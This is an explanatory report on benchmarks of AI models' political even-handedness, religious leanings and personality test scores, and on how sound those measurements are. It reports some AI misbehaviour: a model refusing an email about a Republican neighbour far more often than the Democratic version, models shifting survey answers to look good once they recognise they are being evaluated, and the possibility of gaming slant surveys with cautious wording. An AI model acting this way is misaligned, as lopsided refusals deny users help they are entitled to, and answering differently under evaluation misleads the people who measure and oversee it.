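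All six models now have successors. In September 2026, Anthropic published a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the new model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

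The newest even-handedness scores are from 14 October 2026, when Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This is a weak source because its publisher, The Stochastic Parrot, is a machine-run news site. The site did not find the number of prompt pairs, the judge or the margin of error for the 99% in the Anthropic pages it checked.

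These newer scores cover only Claude models, so they don't update the comparison with rivals. Anthropic also revises the test between releases, so a change of a point or two may not come from the model. If the set still has 1,350 pairs, a model at 99% fails only about 14 of them, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a better one.

### Can a Claude model judge its rivals fairly?

Anthropic used its own model as the judge of its competitors' models, and that judge might favour answers that resemble its own. Anthropic also trained Claude towards the idea of even-handedness that it wrote into the judge's instructions, so Claude's answers may suit those instructions unusually well.

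Anthropic's main reply is that other judges gave similar results. It had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts for each model. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Agreement was only 85% in a similar evaluation with human graders. Two rival models also scored higher than either Claude model, which supports Anthropic's case.

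The percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass and two judges will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges each passed a random 90% of pairs, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 92% then gives κ = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56. Anthropic reports almost the same value, 0.55, for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. GPT-5 therefore agreed with Sonnet 4.5 noticeably less than the other Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance and regards the human figure of 85% as the better benchmark, though that figure comes from a similar evaluation rather than the same pairs. High agreement also doesn't show that the judges are accurate, because models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes.

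The two companies' judges differed most on Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without doing the task. In others, one side got clearly better evidence and structure. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is. The order of the top four models means little, because they are within three points of each other and the judges disagreed on 8% of pairs. Anthropic also describes those four as similar.

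The difference in setups worries me more than the judge does. Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none, and Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The gap between Claude's 95% and GPT-5's 89% is partly due to comparing a finished product with a bare model, although Gemini scored 97% without a system prompt. Anthropic now reports results for Claude both with and without the system prompt.

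The Stochastic Parrot had two outside judges, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the site's own 36 pairs. The judges passed the Claude models on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the margins of error run from 82% to 100%, so the result can't confirm a score of 99%, but it makes gross favoritism by the Claude judge less likely. The site also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email about a Republican neighbor in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

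Anthropic lists further limits. Almost all the topics are American, every topic has equal weight however much people care about it, and the test covers only one reply to one short prompt. A model that starts out balanced could still drift towards the user's side over a long conversation.

### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI published its own test a month earlier, in October 2025. In it, the user asks a question in slanted language, and a good model stays objective whatever the slant. Most requests in Anthropic's test are instead for one side's case, and a good model writes equally good one-sided texts for both sides.

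The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has a charged liberal question, a mild liberal one, a neutral one, a mild conservative one and a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

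GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies. It scored each reply on the five faults in OpenAI's definition of bias and gave a final score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. OpenAI checked and refined the grader using reference answers it had written to show what objectivity should look like, though even these scored above zero.

The highest scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but less so on charged ones, and charged liberal questions biased their answers more than charged conservative ones. When an answer was biased, the model had usually stated an opinion as its own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. It rarely refused to answer or dismissed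 the user's view.

The difference in results between liberal and conservative questions is hard to interpret, because the questions aren't mirror images. On immigration, the charged liberal question mentions children dying while they seek asylum, and the charged conservative one proposes using the military. On family life, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the mild conservative one is about why the media opposes having children young. A model might slip more often on the liberal questions because it leans left, or because those questions are more loaded or demand an opinion more directly. Anthropic's pairs avoid most of this problem, since the two requests differ only in political side.

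OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most of that traffic is not about politics. If the political share were 5.75%, as in Anthropic's US sample, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still low, but the grader and the models it graded come from the same company. Unlike Anthropic's post, OpenAI's does not report how often its grader agreed with human raters or a second judge.

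### IssueBench: what stance does a model take when nobody specifies one?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the prompts for their tests, while Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built those in *IssueBench* from real user prompts. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations and used filters and GPT-4 to find 32,100 about political issues. They then grouped similar messages and identified 212 issues, including capitalism, cryptocurrency regulation and domestic violence.

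To get realistic writing requests, four graduate students went through 8,700 messages in which users wanted help with writing. They replaced the issue with a blank, removed any words that favored a side, and left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. Each of the 212 issues has three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which makes 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

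The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, so every model wrote 5,000 texts per issue and framing. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the texts into five classes, from only positive to only negative, with a separate class for refusals. The researchers checked its labels against 500 texts they had labelled by hand. Llama often confused "only positive" with "mostly positive", but almost never labelled a positive text as negative.

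The eight models tested date from November 2024 or earlier. A model had a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fell into the same class. Each model had one on at least 70% of neutrally framed issues. GPT-4o-mini had a clear default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, which was neutral on 69, positive on 67 and negative on 44.

The list includes 25 issues, such as murder and white supremacy, on which almost nobody would want balanced poems. Even if GPT-4o-mini took a side on all 25, it also took a side on at least 86 others. It was neutral on the ethics of abortion, but the issues it wrote about most positively included gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which divide Americans.

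The models mostly wrote for whichever side the prompt specified. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when prompted for them, and consistently negative texts on 197 issues when prompted for those. It often hedged, though. On 86 of the negatively framed issues, its typical text also mentioned something good.

The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones when told to, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. A default stance can therefore produce the unequal help that paired prompts are designed to detect, such as giving a supporter of carbon cuts an essay without concessions but an opponent an essay with them.

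Röttger and colleagues count such hedging as a mild distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other side's view. Anthropic counts hedging as good when it presents opposing perspectives. The same hedge can therefore improve a model's result on Anthropic's test and worsen it on Röttger and colleagues' test.

The eight models behaved almost identically. The two clearest exceptions were both about Chinese politics. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest Chinese model in the test, was often neutral about internet restrictions that all the others criticized.

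To see whether these stances were partisan, the researchers compared the largest model from each of the four families with US voters on 20 issues. The voters' views came from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no policy questions. The researchers scored voters on each issue from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favor, and scored models by subtracting the share of negative texts from the share of positive ones. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but 3 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

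On 10 of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. I don't think this shows that the models hold extreme views, because the scale measures how consistently a model takes a side, not how strongly. A text that is mostly positive, with some reservations, counts as fully in favor, so a model that wrote the same mildly favorable text every time would score +1, the same as a party whose voters all agreed. The direction of the lean is more reliable, though it rests on 20 issues and a self-selected group of voters.

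The experiments don't explain where the lean comes from. Developers may have trained the models to encourage fairness and kindness, and that could be enough to make them write in favor of same-sex marriage. Röttger and colleagues mention this explanation but can't rule out others.

### What do readers perceive?

All three tests use models to judge the texts, but Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used people in a 2025 study. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and rate their slant. The participants made 180,126 judgments, about 18 per person.

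Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, followed by those of xAI, Elon Musk's company. Google's had the smallest, a quarter of OpenAI's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants that partisans reported must have been small.

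The most informative result is that Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans in seeing a lean to the left. People often think a neutral source is biased against them, but that tendency alone would have led Democrats to see a lean to the right. This makes the finding hard to dismiss as partisan grievance.

One of the questions was whether the US should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that it should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and any deterrent effect, and readers saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. On average, readers saw less slant in such answers, rated them better, trusted them more and were more interested in using the model.

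The neutral answers contained more words like "complex", "balance" and "careful". Readers may have been responding partly to this tone. If so, a model could score better on a survey of perceived slant by adding cautious phrases, without changing which arguments it presents.

Such a survey can show whether an answer seems fair to the people who read it, which matters to a company that wants users on both sides. No judge model can establish this at present. The researchers found that models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased. This is a reason for caution about the other tests in this section too, since a model that scores 99% with a Claude judge may still look slanted to readers.

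Users' perceptions of slant can't show whether an answer is true. Hall concedes that users may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions. Users also can't notice that an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. Their idea of neutral shifts with politics, so the survey would need repeating, but Hall considers a survey of this size too expensive to run regularly.

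Google's models had the least perceived slant in the survey and the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's paired-prompt test. The results for xAI seem to conflict. Its models had the second-most perceived slant in the survey, but Grok 4 had the second-highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's test, at 96%. Grok 4 came out after the survey, so the results are for different models. Both could still be true of the same model, because the survey used direct questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, while most of Anthropic's prompts ask for help with a position the user has already chosen.

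## How are religious leanings tested?

Tests of religious leaning measure whether a model favors religious or secular positions in general, and whether it treats some religions better than others. A single axis from religious to secular can represent the first, but no single axis can represent the second. An axis from Christianity to Islam has no place for Hinduism, and treating Buddhists more favorably than Catholics doesn't make a model more or less secular. Fourteen religions make 91 pairs, and a model may treat each pair differently.

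ChatGPT gets about 70 million questions about religion each week, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). About 45% concern Islam and 34% Christianity.

### How do survey answers become a position on a map?

The most common secular axis comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map countries by applying factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Their map has one axis from traditional to secular-rational values and another from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

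Ten indicators determine a position on the map, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns five to each axis. The five on the traditional-secular axis are the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination. Only the importance of God and part of the indicator about children mention religion. A model can therefore score as secular because its answers accept abortion and express no national pride, even if they rate God as fairly important.

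Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe how a model gets its coordinates. They standardize the average answers of 88 countries, so that questions with different scales become comparable. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of answers along which countries differ most (PC1), and a second, uncorrelated sum that captures most of the remaining difference (PC2). The last step rescales both sums to match the published map:

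self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

secular = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A model's answers go through the same calculation, so the neutral point on the secular axis is roughly the average country, with small countries counting as much as large ones.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses a simpler rule, averaging the standardized answers on each axis. Suppose people rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 4 is one standard deviation towards the secular pole. If it gives average answers to the other four questions on the axis, its coordinate is only 1/5 = 0.2, even though its answer about God was clearly secular.

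### Where do models land?

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 the ten questions. All five scored on the self-expression side, and GPT-4o was closest to Finland. Their positions varied much more on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average, with no trend over time. The well-known conclusion that these models resemble Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries is therefore better supported for personal freedom than for religion.

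The result is harder to interpret because each model's prompt included an instruction to answer as "an average human being". A model that could perfectly predict the world's opinions and followed this instruction would score near the global average, whatever position it would give as its own.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test on 12 models and could place ten. All ten were again on the self-expression side, but six were secular and four traditional. On the secular axis, two small Qwen models scored close to +4, GPT-4o scored +0.18 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored −1.72. These positions are also imprecise. Changing the tone of the system prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by up to 2.4 units across the map, more than the gap between the two OpenAI models on the secular axis.

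To measure this imprecision, Nguyen and Ahmad divided the variation in a model's answers to a question, over repeats and rewordings, by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, which is a good reason not to rank models by their coordinates. However, the ratio also rises when models agree with each other, because the variation between them is smaller, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that a model's answers were erratic.

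The Economist gave the survey to 25 leading models in 2026. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the chart, reports that most models were in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map and were generally more secular than countries with similar values. Grok was the exception and was more traditional than nearly all countries. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, called God extremely important, which suggests that training text affects a model's answers a good deal.

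A model could score as secular because it underestimates how religious much of the world is. To check this, Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer. The estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the countries' real positions, on a version of the map where the average country is 0.40 units from the center. Three models placed countries about 0.05 units too far towards the traditional pole, and Qwen3.6-Plus placed them 0.07 units too far towards the secular one. The estimates capture the differences between societies fairly well, and their errors don't consistently lean secular.

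The models were less accurate when the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults". Their answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the real countries, while placing that population at the center of the map would have given an average distance of 0.40.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked more directly about belief. They put 42 forced-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and repeated each question ten times. The questions covered subjects such as deity, the purpose of life and the source of morality. The models agreed on about half of the positions. One of the five topics that divided them most was whether morality has a transcendent source, so current models don't share one secular worldview. Because the survey has no human norms, it can be used to compare models with each other but not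 with a human population.

### Does a model bring up religion at all?

A model could give moderately religious answers to a survey and still never mention religion to someone who is grieving. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested for this by asking 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions, once each. A judge model scored the role of religion in each answer from 0 to 4, and the paper then reduced the scores to whether religion appeared.

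*FaithfulBench* (2026), a later test of religious advice, reports that the models mentioned religion less often than a representative sample of US adults expected. *JaleesBench* (2026) adds that the models mentioned it more readily on abstract existential questions than on practical personal ones, where people rely on it most.

The neutral point is specific to Americans, and reducing the scores to yes or no loses information. An answer that suggests talking to "a friend, therapist or pastor" counts as much as one that draws on scripture throughout, so models could meet the expected rate while mentioning religion only in passing.

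### Separate statement sets for each religion

Some tests score each religion separately instead of using a single axis. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write sets of statements for many beliefs and traits, including several religions, atheism, political views and personality traits. The tested model answers yes or no to whether it would say each statement. Each set has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements.

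A model can score high on several religions at once. If it agrees with statements about compassion and inner peace, its scores for both Buddhism and Christianity may rise, even if it doesn't agree with the distinctive claims of either.

The models in that study are now old. More training on human ratings led models to express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration. Larger models were also more likely to repeat a user's views back to them, which is a risk in religious tests too if the prompt reveals the user's faith.

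*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) also scored each of 12 US religious groups on how closely a model's answers to opinion questions matched the group's. Atheists had the second-lowest score for OpenAI's early davinci model, but agnostics and atheists had the two highest for text-davinci-003, a later version trained on human feedback. The later model's 12 scores differed by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the groups' order changed, but the model showed no strong preference among them.

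### What happens when only the religion changes?

To compare how a model treats different religions, testers keep a prompt the same and swap the religion, much as paired prompts swap the political side. For *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete sentences that mentioned Muslims, then replaced "Muslim" with the names of other groups. According to the summary in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), about 66% of the completions about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for the other groups.

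The original count relied on keywords. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) refined it by separating out stories in which the character in the prompt was not the attacker. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney found few violent completions in InstructGPT, a successor that OpenAI had trained to be less toxic. But when they used common names associated with each religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt. Training can evidently reduce violent completions for the word "Muslim" without removing the underlying association, so a good swap test should also vary indirect cues such as names.

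Israelsen and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of this kind. In each prompt, a simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The test covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, with one prompt for a switch from each group to each of the others, or 182 prompts in total. Twenty models gave 3,640 answers, and GPT-5.4 rated each from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people also rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's ratings were within one point of theirs in 88% of comparisons.

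For each religion, J is the average rating when users want to join and L is the average when they want to leave. The model's preference is

preference = J − L.

If a model averages 5 for people joining Sikhism and 4 for people leaving it, its preference for Sikhism is +1. The model's asymmetry is the average absolute value of these preferences over all religions.

Every model had some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 had the most. Averaged over the 20 models, preference scores were highest for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The models encouraged people both to become atheists and to stop being atheists, but they encouraged stopping more, so atheism scored low despite the secular positions on the map. By contrast, they discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave.

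A preference is relative to the other religions in the test. Each answer counts once towards joining and once towards leaving, so a model's 14 preferences add up to zero. If a model had a preference of −2.6 for Jehovah's Witnesses, its preferences for the other 13 religions would average +0.2, even if it treated those 13 identically.

The averages also hide disagreement between models. Buddhism came out roughly even on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavored it. For nine of the 14 groups, fewer than 75% of the models agreed on the direction of the preference. Anthropic's models discouraged conversions on average, while the rest encouraged them.

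The overall pattern held when the researchers changed "feeling drawn" to "I've decided", so it is more robust than the coordinates on the cultural map. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge is a weaker part of the study, because it also rated its own answers. It differed from the human raters by 0.8 points on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often described a new faith as an extension of the old one.

### What is a fair answer when religions contradict each other?

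Israelsen and colleagues say only that a model should be consistent, not whether it should encourage or question conversions. They also accept that some asymmetry may have good reasons, since some religions don't take new members and others demand much more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the Jehovah's Witnesses' failed prophecies and the psychological costs that former members report. If the warnings are accurate, leaving them out would serve the user badly. Fairness depends on whether the model raises equally well-documented problems with other religions, which a rating of encouragement doesn't measure.

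Questions of fact are harder still to test. Christians believe that Jesus died on the cross, and most Muslims believe that he did not. A model can't call both claims true without contradicting itself. It could call all religions false, which treats them equally but puts the model at the secular pole. It could also attribute each claim to its believers, which is fair to both but doesn't tell the user what happened. Where historical evidence bears on a claim, an accurate answer may favor one religion's account. The test should then be whether the model applies the same standard of evidence to every religion, not whether it words its answers equally.

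Some test formats rule out a fair answer. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote debates between followers of different religions, and the Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Says It Would Choose Taoism* (2026) reports that when a user made Grok choose a faith, it picked Taoism but added that it was not ranking religions. A forced-choice score would record the choice without that qualification.

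*FaithfulBench* instead tests whether advice upholds the faith that the user professes. A Catholic and a Muslim may get different answers to the same question, and both answers can be fair. This is what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, and it carries the same risk of entrenchment. This standard also gives little guidance when a user is thinking of leaving their faith.

Tests also differ in how they treat a model that declines to take a side. Nguyen and Ahmad left two models off the map, one because it would not answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality, the other because it declined the question on national pride. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again. In the conversion test, a noncommittal reply gets a 4, the neutral point. In the test of everyday advice, an answer that never mentions religion gets a 0, and many such answers count as bias. A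 model that always avoided the subject could therefore look perfectly fair in the conversion test and get the worst possible score in the advice test.

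## What do personality tests of language models measure?

A personality test of a language model records how the model answers questions about itself, such as whether it worries a lot or likes parties. The score may reflect a stable trait, a preference for likeable answers, or a habit of choosing one end of the scale regardless of the question. In the largest comparison so far, this habit accounted for most of the differences between models' default answers. The results look better when a prompt tells a model what kind of person to be, because capable models then give answers that largely fit the description.

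### How does a Big Five questionnaire score a model?

Most of these tests use the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is an axis, so extraversion runs from introverted to extraverted, and neuroticism from calm to anxious. Two common questionnaires are the Big Five Inventory, with 44 items, and the IPIP-NEO, with 300. Of the 60 neuroticism items in the IPIP-NEO, 33 are forward-keyed, such as "I worry about things", and 27 are reverse-keyed, such as "I keep my cool". The tester recodes the reverse-keyed answers and averages all 60.

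*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to three OpenAI models 20 times each and compared their average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of people:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
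| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

People's conscientiousness scores have a standard deviation of 0.73, so GPT-5 scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average person. Its scores are also repeatable, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37 over the 20 runs. But repeatability doesn't show what produces the scores, because a model that always picked the most flattering answer would also get repeatable scores.

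The direction of a personality leaning also depends on the choice of neutral point. GPT-4o's extraversion score of 3.15 makes it slightly extraverted compared with the middle of the scale, but slightly introverted compared with people.

### What did the best-known validation study establish?

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models' personality test scores meet the standards psychologists set for tests of people. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School, in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, described the work as the "first scientifically validated" personality test framework for chatbots.

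Validating a test requires many respondents who differ from each other. The researchers simulated 1,250 respondents with each of 18 models by combining 50 short biographies, 5 ways of introducing an item and 5 ways of presenting the answer options. In the prompt, they told the model to respond in a way that matched the biography, such as one of someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The model saw one item at a time, and the researchers recorded the answer option it gave the highest probability.

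They then made four checks:

- Reliability: do answers to items about the same trait rise and fall together?
- Convergent validity: do scores on the IPIP-NEO correlate with scores for the same trait on the Big Five Inventory?
- Discriminant validity: is that correlation higher than the correlations with other traits, by at least 0.40 on average?
- Criterion validity: do the scores correlate with related tests as they do in people? For example, agreeable people score low on aggression.

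Models trained to follow instructions did much better than base models, which have only learned to predict text. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. It was 0.82 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.00 for the base version. Discriminant validity was harder to achieve. GPT-4o passed with a margin of 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28.

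All the variation in this study comes from prompts given to a single model. The study shows that a capable model's answers change coherently with the prompt, but not that GPT-4o and Llama 2 have different personalities, or that either has one without a biography in the prompt.

Serapio-García and colleagues also used prompts to change the models' traits. They used 104 adjectives, mostly from opposed pairs such as "silent" and "talkative" or "lazy" and "hardworking", and added words such as "a bit" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by 3.67 of a possible 4 points, while the median score of the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct moved by only 0.78. Control was weaker when the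 prompt set all five traits at once.

Much of this success requires only that the model understand the words. If a prompt describes someone as extremely talkative, the model can easily infer how that person would answer an item about being talkative. The requested traits also showed up in social media posts that the models wrote, which is better evidence. But when Flan-PaLM 540B was prompted to be extremely low in openness, it wrote posts with conservative political views, so a prompt about personality can also move a model on a political axis.

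*MindShift* makes a similar case for the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. Prompting large models towards or away from a trait moved their scores in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The inventory's built-in scales for detecting inconsistent answers also flagged the models whose results could not be trusted. *MindShift* concludes that the inventory is valid for language models, but this evidence also concerns how models respond to prompts.

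Trait control has since become more precise. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, trained small add-ons that convert five target scores, each from 0 to 100, into input for a model. On two questionnaires not used in training, the resulting scores correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99. Human readers of conversations between two such agents correctly picked the one with more of a given trait 79% of the time, compared with 73% when ordinary prompts set the traits and 50% by chance. Some pairs had similar targets, so readers could not have been right every time, but the trait was still much less obvious in conversation than in the questionnaire scores.

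### Do models answer to look good?

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores depend on how many questions they are given at once. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The researchers gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from four companies, starting a new session for each batch.

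When GPT-4 received 20 questions per prompt instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores for the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. All the models' scores moved towards the desirable poles, but going from one question to ten shifted Llama 3's by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognize that someone is evaluating them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Seeing many questions together might also change the answers in other ways, such as by making them more consistent with each other. However, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect on a single question as showing it five questions at once, which supports the researchers'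 explanation.

Rewriting every item as its opposite cut GPT-4's shift to 0.54 standard deviations, less than half its original size. A pure preference for desirable answers shouldn't depend on whether the items are reversed, so something else was probably affecting the answers too. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already reported that models respond to reverse-keyed items differently from people, and that answers from models told to play different personalities don't separate clearly into five independent traits the way people's answers do.

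### Separating a trait from response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide a way to measure how much of a score comes from response bias. They describe each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + response bias + noise.

The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias is positive if a model tends to choose high answers and negative if it tends to choose low ones.

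Noise averages out over many items. The mean answer to forward-keyed items is then trait + bias, and the mean answer to reverse-keyed items, before recoding, is 2 × midpoint − trait + bias. A stronger trait moves these two means in opposite directions, but a stronger bias moves them in the same direction. This makes it possible to calculate both:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

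bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint.

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones. It mostly agrees both with statements that it worries and with statements that it stays calm. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.3, just above the middle of the scale, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.9.

This model would score 4.2 and look anxious on a questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items. With only the reverse-keyed items, it would score 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 after recoding and look calm. A tester could get either profile from the same model by choosing the items.

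With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the score is the average of 4.2 and 2.4, which is 3.3, and the bias cancels. In general, the bias shifts the final score by

bias × (share of forward-keyed items − share of reverse-keyed items).

That is 0.9 × 6/60 = 0.09 points for the 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items of the IPIP-NEO, and the full 0.9 points for a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items.

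### What did 56 models and 20,993 people show?

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models (46 open and 10 proprietary) and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. They presented each item in a new chat, without a biography or personality description, and counted each model as one respondent.

For each trait, the researchers calculated the correlation between the respondents' forward and reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, those with high forward means also have high reverse means, and the correlation is positive.

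| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The signs are opposite for all five traits. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 when these models were excluded.

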